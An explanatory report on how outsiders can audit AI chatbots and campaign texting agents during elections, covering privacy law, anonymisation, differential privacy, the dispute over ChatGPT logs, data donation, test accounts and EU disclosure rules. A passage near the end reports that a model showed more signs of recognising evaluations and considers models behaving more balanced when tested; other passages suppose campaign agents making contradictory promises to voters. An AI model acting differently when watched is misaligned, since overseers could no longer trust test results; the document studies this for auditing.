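The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives data about political opinions the same special protection as data about health, religion and ethnic origin. Under Article 9, organisations may not process such data unless an exception applies, such as when the person has given explicit consent or has plainly made the information public. Another exception covers research, but it requires a basis in EU or national law and safeguards for the people concerned.

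In a 2022 case about Lithuanian officials' declarations of interests, the EU's Court of Justice held that the special rules for sensitive data also cover data that reveals a sensitive characteristic indirectly. A conversation about rent limits could therefore be covered if it indicates how the person is likely to vote, even if they never name a party.

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, but data is anonymous only if no one could identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use. A company that replaces phone numbers with codes and keeps the key still holds personal data. In 2025 the Court of Justice held that the same coded data may not be personal for a recipient who has no realistic way of identifying anyone. That could make it easier to share logs with auditors, but an auditor might be able to identify the author of a long conversation from its content, even without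 the key.

### Removing names

The simplest precaution is to have software find and blank out names, phone numbers, addresses and account numbers. But the remaining text can still identify someone, as people knew long before chatbots. In August 2006 the internet company AOL released the search queries of 650,000 users without their names. Two New York Times reporters identified one woman from her queries, which included searches for landscapers in her town and for people who shared her surname. OpenAI (2025) recounted this in a court brief in the copyright case that the newspaper has brought against it.

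Re-identification usually works by combining ordinary facts. Suppose 240 of the 8,000 adults in a ward, a small electoral district, are landlords. If one in ten of those landlords is divorced, and one in twenty of the divorced landlords is a teacher, about one person in the ward fits all three facts.

A conversation with a chatbot can contain dozens of personal details. OpenAI, as reported in The Decoder, describes ChatGPT logs as unstructured, often longer than 5,000 words, and says they may include addresses or passwords. Someone trying to identify the user behind a log could use a language model to guess more details from the text, as the Zurich researchers did from Reddit posts.

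Removing names leaves most of the private content in place, even when nobody can be identified. OpenAI told the court that its own process was not designed to remove medical details, financial information or confidential source code. Removing more would protect people better but damage the evidence. A filter that blanks every name and place will delete the names of the candidate and the ward along with the voter's, so an auditor cannot tell who promised what to whom.

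### Minimum group sizes

An archive that publishes only counts can still expose someone. If it shows how many people in each ward heard that the candidate would block a rent cap, a count of one in a small ward may identify that person. Statistical agencies often withhold counts below a minimum for this reason.

Suppose 12 voters in one ward received a particular false claim. The archive could publish that figure if its minimum count were 10, but not if it were 20. It could combine the ward with neighbouring wards until the total was large enough, but the auditor could then no longer tell that the campaign had concentrated on one ward.

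Minimum group sizes also fail when someone can compare two tables. If one table shows that 57 people in a ward asked about debt, and another shows that 56 of them were not councillors, subtraction reveals that one councillor asked, even though both numbers are well above the minimum. To prevent this, the archive has to withhold further figures, and working out which ones gets harder as users ask for more tables.

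People in a large group can be exposed too. If all 60 people on a contact list asked about debt, anyone who knows that a neighbour is on the list also knows that the neighbour asked about debt.

### Summaries of similar conversations

Researchers can only count what they have already thought to look for. Anthropic, which develops Claude, designed Clio (2024) to find patterns in conversations without its analysts having to read them.

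Clio uses a language model to write a short summary of each conversation, with instructions to leave out identifying details. Software then converts each summary into numbers that represent its meaning and groups summaries with similar numbers into clusters. A model writes a title and description for each cluster, again leaving out private details. Clio drops clusters that contain too few separate accounts or conversations, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for anything private. Analysts see each cluster's description and size, arranged from broad subjects to narrow ones.

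Anthropic tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose subjects the company already knew. Clio reconstructed the mix of subjects with 94% accuracy. In its own research on how people use ChatGPT, OpenAI said it removed identifying details from a million messages and did not let anyone on the research team read them.

A system like this could give an auditor a good overview of what voters ask a campaign agent, and might show that the agent keeps raising immigration with people who asked about buses. It is poorly suited to finding the contradictory promise made to 25 landlords in the earlier example. A summary might record only that the voter asked about rents and the agent explained the candidate's position. Even if the summaries mentioned the promise, Clio might put those 25 conversations into a large cluster about housing, or group them separately and then drop the cluster for being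 too small. An auditor could instruct the first model to record every statement about rent caps, but she would know to do so only if she already suspected a problem there.

Clio's protections also lack a mathematical guarantee. They depend on models following instructions and on accounts belonging to different people. Someone could open several accounts and write conversations resembling one real person's to push a cluster containing that person over the minimum size.

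Urania (2025), from researchers at Google, replaces some of these rules with a formal guarantee called differential privacy. It adds random noise when it forms the clusters and when it counts the keywords in each one. A language model then writes each cluster's description from the keywords, without seeing the conversations.

### Twelve voters in one ward

Differential privacy limits how much a published result can depend on any one person. Imagine two sets of logs that are identical except that one includes a particular voter and the other does not. A method of producing results is differentially private if, for every group of possible results *S*,

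P(result in *S* with her) ≤ e^ε × P(result in *S* without her)

and the same holds with the two sets swapped. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 1, including her can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely. At ε = 0.1 the limit is 1.1 times, so even someone who knows everything about the other voters learns very little about her.

For a simple count, the archive can achieve this by adding a random number from the Laplace distribution, in which numbers become rarer the further they are from zero in either direction. If each voter can change the count by at most one, the noise has a standard deviation (its typical size) of √2/ε.

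The table applies this to the 12 voters who received the false claim.

| | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the noise | About 1.4 | About 14 |
| Range that contains the published figure 95% of the time | 9 to 15 | −18 to 42 |
| Chance that a ward with no recipients shows 12 or more | About 3 in a million | 15% |

At ε = 1 the auditor can still tell that something happened in the ward, but not at ε = 0.1. At that setting, noise alone would produce a figure of 12 or more in about 150 of every 1,000 wards where nobody received the claim.

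Using ε = 1 for every count would weaken the protection, because privacy loss adds up each time the archive publishes another count that includes the same person. If the archive promises each voter a total of ε = 1 and publishes ten such counts, it can use only 0.1 for each. An auditor would want many more than ten. If an archive counted 37 claims for each voter, about as many as unrestricted AI made per conversation in the comparison with human experts, a total of ε = 1 would give the noise in every count a standard deviation of about 52. Dividing the counts by ward requires no extra noise, because each voter lives in only one ward. More advanced methods use up the total more slowly, but they still have to add more noise as the number of counts grows.

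Minimum group sizes and added noise barely affect the counts for widespread messages. If 3,100 voters heard a promise, noise of 14 changes the figure by less than half a percent. But auditors have less need of an archive to learn what a campaign tells everyone. They most want to find rare messages aimed at small groups, which both measures suppress. The noise protects the privacy of the same 12 people who were misled, so no choice of ε can reveal the group clearly while hiding it well.

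An instruction to hide the rent cap from landlords contains no voter's personal data, so an archive could publish it word for word without this protection. But a narrow message may be produced without any such instruction.

Noise can also make a company's mistakes harder to spot. In 2020 Facebook gave academics a differentially private dataset about the web links its users shared and viewed. In 2021 Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, noticed that the dataset's totals did not match a report Facebook had published. Facebook had accidentally left out about half of its American users. Researchers who had worked only with the dataset had no original records to check it against.

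### Rooms that the logs cannot leave

A secure research room keeps conversation logs detailed but restricts who can see them and what those people can take away. National statistics offices have long used such rooms, physical or virtual, for tax and health records. Researchers apply with a specific project, sign a confidentiality agreement and work on a computer that they cannot copy data from. Staff check each table or note before it leaves the room.

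This is the most promising method for the 12 voters. An approved researcher could read their conversations, confirm that they all contain the same false claim, and find that all 12 voters were on one contact list. She could then publish the claim and describe the list in general terms without quoting anyone. The checkers would still have to decide whether she could name the ward.

The researcher is still a stranger reading what those voters wrote, perhaps including things they have told nobody else. Removing names first reduces the harm if the researcher happens to know one of them. Differential privacy can also protect the tables that are released, though the noise it adds would again make small counts unreliable.

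It also matters who controls the room and the computers used for an inspection. The New York Times and other news organisations suing OpenAI had to inspect its training data in a room in San Francisco, on laptops that OpenAI supplied. In a motion asking the court to penalise the company, the News Plaintiffs (2026) describe nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They say OpenAI refused to install some of the software they had requested and shut down searches that were already running. They say its engineers later erased all their programs and search results from one of the machines.

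This is one side's account of a lawsuit, and OpenAI rejects the motion's allegations. But an auditor who depends on the audited company's computers is vulnerable to such problems, even accidental ones. The company could also learn from her searches what she suspects. An independent body would be a better host, although it would have to protect data that hackers would badly want.

### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

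The same lawsuit produced the most extensive test so far of whether outsiders can examine private AI conversations. The Times sued in December 2023, and the news organisations later asked for ChatGPT logs to find out how often the chatbot reproduced their articles. They proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations, then 120 million, and eventually accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million.

The sample ran from December 2022 to November 2024 and left out business and education customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). It also left out customers who use the models through OpenAI's API. Campaign vendors would normally connect their agents to a provider's model through an API, so a similar sample would be of little use for auditing those agents.

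The two sides then disagreed about how much of the sample the plaintiffs could see. OpenAI proposed to search it for text that matched the plaintiffs' articles, hand over the matches, and use classifiers to produce statistics about the rest. It cited the plaintiffs' own estimate that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations were relevant, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. It warned that handing over the whole sample would be one of the largest transfers of private information ever ordered by a US district court.

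In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million ChatGPT logs in the sample. She later explained that the other conversations mattered too, because OpenAI's defence relied partly on how people use ChatGPT for unrelated purposes. To protect users, she relied on OpenAI's removal of identifying details, the sample's small size relative to the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, and a court order keeping the material confidential. Belanger (2026) reported in *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* that the plaintiffs could search the logs but could not copy or print irrelevant data.

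District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the decision on 5 January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI had compared the users to people whose phone calls investigators had secretly recorded. Stein thought the users' privacy interest was weaker, because they had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily. That reasoning would help an auditor in an American court but fits badly with the GDPR, which still protects people's political opinions after they type them into a chatbot. The Times had successfully resisted handing over the logs of its own AI tool, citing the need to protect its journalists' work.

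OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025 after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions, which Wang estimated at over a thousand per conversation. *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs 'mindboggling,' US judge says* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) reported that she called this "frankly mindboggling" at a hearing on 15 January and told the company to redo the work and redact less. She also said the data was unusable.

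A new version followed a week later. The News Plaintiffs say it still hid many of their names and web addresses, which made it harder to search for their articles. A political audit would have a similar problem if candidates' names were blanked out of the logs.

The plaintiffs also dispute whether the sample was still representative. OpenAI replaced about a tenth of the conversations they had selected, because it had deleted more than a million and lost another 731,402 to what it called a processing error. The plaintiffs say the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had looked up web pages. They also accuse OpenAI of continuing to delete logs after Wang ordered it in May 2025 to keep them. Deleting old conversations is normally good for users' privacy, so an auditor would need her sample copied and sealed as soon as she chose it.

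According to the plaintiffs, OpenAI had already removed identifying details from a larger set of 78 million conversations by June 2023 for its own tests. In March 2026 Wang ordered the company to produce 88 million more logs, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported. These logs dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected books and articles. The plaintiffs say the order covered the 78 million conversations, and that OpenAI then told them the set had been available on an inspection machine since April 2025.

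The plaintiffs first asked for logs in May 2024 and did not get a version with fewer redactions until January 2026, even though a judge could compel the company to cooperate. An auditor who faced the same delay with a campaign's logs would get them long after the election.

In July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million logs and to tell the jury about the deletions. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" and accused the Times of trying to invade the privacy of people unconnected with the case, according to Associated Press' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). In its formal reply in August, the company said the plaintiffs were trying to avoid proving their case, MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026) reported. At the start of November the two sides were still waiting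 for a ruling on whether the copying was lawful, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

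## What can outsiders learn from test accounts and from messages users hand over?

Getting conversation logs from a company can take longer than an election campaign, as the news organisations suing OpenAI found. Outsiders can get some evidence faster without the company's help, either by asking users for copies of what they saw, which researchers call data donation, or by posing as users and recording the replies. Donated messages are genuine, but they come only from people willing to share them. Researchers can use test accounts to learn what makes a system change its answer, but not what it told any real voter.

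### Volunteers who shared their Facebook ads

Journalists and researchers were collecting political ads from volunteers before Facebook opened its library. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, began in 2017 and put the ads in a public database, according to The Markup's *Facebook vs. Independent Research* (2021). Who Targets Me released its own tool, also in 2017, and more than 100,000 people have since installed it. The tool is a browser extension, a small program that users add to their web browser. It copies the political ads that appear on their Facebook page and sends the copies to the researchers.

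New York University's Ad Observatory, which opened in September 2020, grew out of ProPublica's project. Its extension, Ad Observer, also copied Facebook's explanation of why a user was seeing an ad. The volunteers' copies therefore linked targeting information to a particular ad, which Facebook's library did not do, and could include political ads that Facebook had failed to label.

The Australian Ad Observatory collected hundreds of thousands of ads from volunteers during the country's 2022 election and found some undisclosed political ads among them. In *'Dark ads' challenge truth and our democracy*, Angus and Andrejevic (2025) point out that ad libraries reveal little about which combination of ads one person saw. A volunteer's collection shows that combination. Browser extensions cannot collect ads shown in phone apps, where many people now spend their time, so for the 2025 election the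 project prepared a mobile tool that could detect political ads on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

### Facebook's dispute with New York University

On 3 August 2021 Facebook announced that it had disabled the New York researchers' personal accounts. It also cut off their access to its APIs and disabled other apps and pages connected with the project (Wagner and Nix, 2021, *Facebook Disables Accounts Tied to NYU Research Project*). The company complained that the extension evaded its detection systems and collected usernames, ads, links to user profiles and the targeting explanations, according to Rappler's *Facebook disables New York University accounts studying political ads on platform*. Its spokesman Andy Stone cited the Cambridge Analytica scandal and the $5 billion fine Facebook had paid to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator.

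Facebook's privacy argument was weak. Tech Policy Press noted that the "users" who had not consented were advertisers, whose ads were public and already in Facebook's archive. Mozilla had audited the project's privacy practices and rejected the company's claims, according to The Verge's *Facebook's ban of third-party researchers 'deeply concerning'* (2021). Facebook also said it was complying with FTC rules, but the FTC denied this, according to NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *Facebook Disables Ad Observatory; Academicians and Journalists Fire Back*.

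Laura Edelson, one of the researchers, said the ban came hours after the team told Facebook it was studying disinformation about the 6 January attack on the US Capitol. The timing suggests a motive but doesn't prove one. In a statement quoted by Flux (2021), she said the ban also cut off more than two dozen other researchers and journalists who got Facebook data through the project. Edelson and McCoy (2021) wrote in *Facebook is obstructing our work on disinformation. Other researchers could be next* that they had to suspend several investigations.

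Data donation does not require a company's permission, but the company can obstruct it. A project that collects ChatGPT conversations would be vulnerable in the same way if its staff needed OpenAI accounts for their other work.

### Ways to donate a chat

A chatbot conversation is in some ways easier to donate than an ad, because the provider normally keeps a copy that the user can retrieve. ChatGPT users can download their whole history as a file. For *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), 36 American undergraduates handed over this full export for $10 each, so they could not simply pick out their most presentable conversations.

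The GDPR also gives people in the EU a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people used this right to obtain their ChatGPT data and uploaded the files to the researchers' website. The files included both sides of each conversation, with the time and the model that replied. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) used the same histories to study what ChatGPT's memory stores about people. A political auditor would want these stored memories too, since they can change the system's answers. A European voter could send a similar request to a campaign or its vendor, and might learn what its AI agent had recorded about her.

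If a service has no convenient way to export conversations, researchers can build a tool to do it. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) used a Chrome extension to collect conversations from Character.AI, a service on which people chat with invented characters. Participants could review their conversations and black out anything sensitive on their own computers before uploading them, so the researchers never received the text they had removed.

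Voters can share a campaign agent's texts without special software, by forwarding them or sending screenshots, as somebody evidently did with the opening message in Wisconsin. To be useful as evidence, a donation should include the whole thread, the sender's number and the times of the messages. Screenshots are easy to forge, so researchers would want either similar messages donated by several voters or confirmation from the vendor's log.

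In the largest of the recent collections, 1,252 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria donated 202,590 ChatGPT conversations in February 2026. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) used them to study health privacy. Software replaced names and places with generic labels as soon as the files arrived.

Only a small part of such a collection will concern politics. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, classified 4.30 million conversations from three public datasets and found political content in 3.9% of them. His broad definition includes drafting a complaint to a government agency, and most of the political requests were practical, such as asking for information or help with a document. The February 2026 donors averaged about 160 conversations each. If Zu's percentage applied to them, each would have had about six political conversations in their entire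 time on ChatGPT, few of them about an election. This estimate is rough because Zu's datasets are not a representative sample of users either, but it suggests that an election study would need thousands of donors.

### Who volunteers

Most people do not hand over their chats, even for money. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) describes an earlier study of 2,884 experienced survey-takers who regularly used ChatGPT. Only 767 of them (27%) completed the study and donated their history. When the researchers contacted those 767 again for a follow-up, they received histories from 425.

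Donors also differ from other users. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, the 237 people who donated had typically used chatbots for longer and disclosed more about themselves than those who declined. They were also more often single and reported lower well-being. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how likely each person was to donate and adjusted their results to match. This adjustment works only if they measured the right characteristics. A political study would need to account for distrust of universities and the press, which is probably more common among some parties' voters and could keep those voters out of the sample.

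The collection date also matters. Zu found that American users' political messages became more opinionated and emotional after the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election. Chats from an ordinary month may therefore differ from those in the last week of a campaign.

Even a perfect transcript leaves out most of the chatbot's configuration. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) analysed conversations that users of two companion apps had donated. The transcripts did not record how the user or the company had set up each character, so the researchers could only report averages across many different characters. A donated chat with a campaign's chatbot would also lack this information.

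Conversations with campaign texting agents are also hard to sample because few recipients reply. In Wisconsin, about 1% did. If 1,000 randomly chosen recipients had agreed in advance to share everything they received, the researchers would have had 1,000 copies of the opening message but only about nine conversations. From those, they could have learned roughly what the agent sounds like, but they would almost certainly have missed a promise it made to a few dozen people.

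### Posing as voters

Testers can question a chatbot themselves instead of waiting for volunteers. They invent profiles that differ in one respect, such as a Republican and a Democrat with the same age, job and town. They ask the chatbot the same questions under each profile, in a new conversation every time, and compare the answers.

Researchers using test accounts also have to repeat each question, because a chatbot's answers vary at random. Suppose a chatbot recommends a candidate in six of ten conversations with a Republican test account and in four of ten with a Democratic one. If it were equally likely to recommend her or not to either account, a gap at least that large would appear in about half of all such tests. With 100 conversations per account, a gap at least as large as 60 to 40 would appear in less than 1% of tests.

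Most tests also need a standard for a good answer. The Dutch data protection authority had an unusually clear one when it tested chatbots before the parliamentary election of 29 October 2025. The Netherlands has two established online voting aids, StemWijzer and Kieskompas, which compare a voter's views with the parties' positions. The authority gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat fictitious voters whose views matched particular parties and asked for voting advice. Accounts of the scale differ. *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025) reports 200 profiles for each party in parliament, while *Don't ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (Al Jazeera, 2025) gives a total of 1,500.

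The chatbots put either the far-right PVV (30%) or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA (25%) first in more than 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in over 80%, according to Dutch News' *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025). Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) reports that some parties, including the Christian Democrats, almost never came first, even for voters whose views matched theirs exactly. If each party had the same number of matching profiles, a reliable adviser would have recommended them all about equally often, however popular each party was.

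The test is strong evidence that these chatbots gave bad voting advice to people who described their views in this way. It did not measure how many Dutch voters asked for advice or followed it. The pattern may also be limited to countries with many parties, where a chatbot can plausibly substitute a large party for a small one.

### Testing assistants before the US midterms

American tests in 2026 mostly checked facts about voting. The most thorough is *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation. In June 2026 the researchers put a total of 2,400 prompts to six models. For each of ten states, they wrote 15 ordinary questions on topics such as voter registration and postal voting, and five leading questions based on false or disputed claims. They asked every question in English and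 Spanish. Before marking the responses to the ordinary questions, they compiled full answers from official sources.

In English, 71% of the answers to ordinary questions were accurate and complete, and 12% were outdated or wrong. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. In Spanish, only 55% were accurate and complete, and every model did worse than it did in English. The models handled the leading questions much better, and none endorsed the false claim more than 4% of the time.

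The ranking of the models is less certain than these totals. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 89% in English and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 84%, but each model answered only 150 ordinary questions, with one attempt per question, so the five-point gap could easily be due to chance. DeepSeek's 63% is too far behind for chance to explain. De la Fuente and colleagues chose states with recent rule changes or a history of controversy, so the error rates are probably higher than they would be nationwide.

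Chatbots did much worse in another test. Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions on many news topics, and 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Nearly 36% contained a factual error. An answer presumably failed if it had a fault on any one of the three criteria, and questions about election news are harder to mark than questions about deadlines. *Polistemics* (2026) noted in July that no standardised audit exists, so each team still chooses its own questions and definition of failure.

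### Changing one sentence in the memory

None of these factual tests covered personalisation. De la Fuente and colleagues deliberately started every conversation without a user history. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) instead studied how a single remembered fact changes the sources an assistant cites.

Hagar took five questions about the midterms and prepared ten search results for each: three each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers, and one containing a false claim or conspiracy theory. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered the questions with different one-sentence notes about the user in their memory, or with no note. Hagar ran every combination ten times, for a total of 3,000 trials, and matched each answer given with a note to one the same model gave without a note after seeing the same results in the same order.

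| Note in the model's memory | Effect on the sources it cited |
|---|---|
| Likes to read a named publisher | That publisher was among the first three sources in 33 to 39 more answers per 100 |
| Republican | A shift to the right, equal to swapping one left-leaning source for a right-leaning one in about a fifth of answers |
| Democrat | A smaller shift to the left, possibly by chance |
| Distrusts the mainstream media and suspects problems with the election | A shift to the right as large as for a Republican, and 6 more answers per 100 that cited the false or conspiratorial article |
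| College professor or real estate broker | No clear effect |
| Keeps a houseplant | No detectable effect |

The houseplant note makes the other results more convincing, because having a note in memory did not by itself change the sources. The average for false articles combines very different rates across companies. Claude Opus 5.5 cited them in 54% of answers when the user distrusted the media and 24% when it had no note, while OpenAI's three models never cited them. An answer can cite an article to reject it, though, and Hagar did not measure whether the answers themselves became more partisan.

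Hagar had to build an assistant from open-source software to control everything except the note, and commercial assistants may use memories differently. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes a test of ChatGPT itself. Researchers saved the views of two political personas to its memory, then asked each persona's account the same eight questions. This is closer to what a voter would experience, but the researchers could not see or control how ChatGPT used the saved views.

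### Where tests differ from real use

Many testers send their questions through a developer interface, because typing thousands of them into an app is slow. De la Fuente and colleagues did this for five of their six models and warn that the interface may lack the consumer product's instructions, filters and election safeguards. This difference matters more as companies add such safeguards. OpenAI's plans for the midterms include showing users reliable information about voting and monitoring its models for political bias (*Election information and safeguards in 2026*). A test through the developer interface might miss improvements or faults that exist only in the app.

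Real users also continue the conversation after the first answer, which can change the result. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Claude at first refused a request from Mia Taylor, the Los Angeles voter who photographed her ballot, but named a candidate once she had told it her politics. A test with one question would have recorded only the refusal. Testers can script follow-up questions or have software play the user, as in the 6,000-conversation audit of persuasive techniques. But a script cannot react to an unexpected answer, and software may not push back, lose interest or confide in the chatbot the way a person would. An invented user also lacks the months of chats from which a real assistant builds a profile of someone.

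Test accounts mostly can't reach campaign agents, which text people on the campaign's contact list. A tester with a new phone number and an invented name isn't on that list. Even if the agent replied, it would have none of the voter-file data that shapes its conversations with real voters. Researchers could have real voters on the list ask the agent agreed questions and pass on the answers, but they still wouldn't know what data the campaign held on each voter.

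A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026). A list of neatly worded questions about rival candidates looks much more like a test than a photograph of a ballot does. None of the election tests described here measured whether this affected the answers, but if a model took more care to be balanced when tested, the results would make it look more balanced than it is.

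Finally, results go out of date quickly. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, argue that researchers should ask the same questions every day or week, since nobody can find out later what a chatbot would have said last month. Their system, AI Watchman, does this for hundreds of topics. In September 2025, while Texas was debating a bill on abortion medication, AI Watchman recorded a rise in GPT-5's refusals to answer abortion prompts, which disappeared a week later. Metaxa and Engler can't say whether the company caused the change, but a single test before or after that week would have missed it.

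*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the most extensive example so far. An MIT-led team put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily between July and November 2024. Kulp's *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* (2025) reports that the team collected over 16 million responses and found that the traits the models associated with each candidate shifted during the campaign. The team also added phrases such as "I am a Republican" to otherwise identical questions. Repeating questions on this scale is expensive, and it records only the answers to questions chosen in advance.

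### Combining donated chats with tests

Test accounts and donated chats can each make up for some of the other's weaknesses. Donated chats show testers how people phrase political questions and which follow-ups they ask. With permission, testers could also use donors' saved memories as profiles instead of inventing them. They could then change one detail, such as the donor's party, and run the conversation 100 times with each version. If the two sets of answers differed, the testers could attribute the difference to that detail.

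If the answers in chats donated by app users differ consistently from those the developer interface gives to the same questions, tests run through that interface are a poor substitute for the product. The same comparison could also help show whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, since most people who donate old chats did not know at the time that anyone would study them.

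Researchers can also recruit real people to talk to a system whose configuration they control. *When Chatbots Accommodate* draws on a study in which 110 participants chatted weekly for four weeks with a GPT-4.1 chatbot that remembered earlier sessions. The researchers wrote the chatbot's instructions, so they had the main information that donated transcripts lack. A political version could compare instructions that campaigns are likely to use, but it would not show which ones they do use.

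Outsiders can combine these methods to show that a system gave a particular answer to real people, that it tends to repeat the answer, and that some detail about the user makes the answer more likely. This is enough to expose a chatbot that gives voters the wrong election date or steers them towards two parties. One authenticated conversation can prove that a campaign agent made a promise, and two from different voters can prove that it contradicted itself.

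Outsiders cannot prove that something did not happen. If none of 300 randomly chosen conversations with a campaign agent contained a certain false promise, the agent could still plausibly have made it in 1% of all its conversations, or 250 times in 25,000. Donated conversations are not randomly chosen, so even 1% would be too low an estimate if the voters who received the promise were less willing to share their texts. Only the campaign or its vendor has the complete logs and contact lists that could settle the question.

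## What must AI companies and campaigns disclose today, and what has been proposed?

Neither EU law nor the American state laws on bots give outsiders routine access to a campaign agent's conversation logs. The EU has the most extensive rules, but several of the most important ones for AI systems do not take effect until 2027. The American laws deal mainly with whether a campaign discloses that a bot is talking, and they do not cover many of the texting agents that campaigns used in 2026.

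### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, which brings it under the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act. Only Google Search and Bing had held that status before. The threshold for designation is 45 million average monthly users in the EU. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

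As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not yet have to meet the extra duties. The Commission's press release, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, allows four months from the day the Commission notified the company, "i.e. by January 2027". Press reports give earlier deadlines. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU's DSA* (2026) gives the end of November, and PPC Land gives the end of December.

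It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU* quotes the Act's definition of a search engine, which includes any service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" and returns results in any format. ChatGPT can search the web, and now sometimes does so without being asked. But the 159.1 million people are users of its search function, and many conversations involve no search. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", while OpenAI's statement in PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU* refers only to "ChatGPT search".

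In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note that the decision does not seem to separate ChatGPT's search and chat functions. They argue that the chat function could count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would also have to assess. If a voter asks about rents and ChatGPT looks up the candidates' websites, the Act plainly covers the answer. If ChatGPT answers from its training alone, coverage depends on how the Commission and the courts interpret "related system". A campaign agent that a vendor builds on OpenAI's models is a separate product and is probably not covered.

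### Risk reports, audits and researcher access

From January, OpenAI must assess the serious risks its service creates for society, including risks to elections, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. It must repeat the assessment every year. According to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026), it must also do so before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The assessment could naturally cover whether the service gives wrong voting dates or treats rival candidates unequally, but OpenAI writes it itself.

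An independent auditor then checks each year whether the company has met its duties. The company chooses the auditor, as Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) points out in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*. OpenAI must eventually publish its assessment and the audit report, minus confidential details. The first companies in this tier came under the rules in August 2023, and their first assessments became public in November 2024. On the same timetable, OpenAI's would become public in spring 2028.

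Article 40(4) of the Act could give outsiders better evidence sooner by letting vetted researchers request non-public data to study these risks or to check whether OpenAI's countermeasures work. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, decides on requests to OpenAI, whose EU company is in Dublin. OpenAI may ask for changes if a request would expose trade secrets or create a security risk.

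A vetted team could request data on how often ChatGPT recommends a candidate, or propose reading a sample of political conversations in a secure research room. Nobody has tested whether a regulator would approve the second request. There is little experience with other requests to draw on. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit research group, is using Article 40(4) to study whether Google's AI-written search summaries draw readers away from news sites, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine. Germany's regulator had received eight applications by the end of 2025, and applicants had withdrawn six of them, PPC Land reports. The detailed procedure had started only that October, so these numbers are weak evidence of how it will work once researchers are used to it.

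Article 40(12) lets a wider group of researchers, including those at non-profits, collect data that is publicly accessible on the service. This helps them study Facebook, where many posts are public, but is less useful for studying ChatGPT, where conversations normally aren't public.

### The dispute over context hints

OpenAI must also open an ad repository under Article 39. Olaizola Rosenblat argues that it will be useful only if it includes advertisers' "context hints", which describe the conversations they want their ads to appear beside. People using the repository could then see whether a company had asked to advertise to people discussing their symptoms or their marriages. If OpenAI ever accepts political ads, the hints would also show which worries a campaign hoped to exploit.

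The Act requires disclosure of targeting criteria for ads aimed at "particular groups of recipients", and OpenAI may object that a hint describes a conversation, not a group of people. The objection is weak, since "people who are discussing an eviction" is a group in any ordinary sense, but the Act's wording allows for it.

The Act also requires very large services to offer at least one way of recommending content without profiling the user. Olaizola Rosenblat thinks that letting people switch off ChatGPT's memory and use temporary chats might satisfy this rule. These settings would do little to limit tailoring within a conversation.

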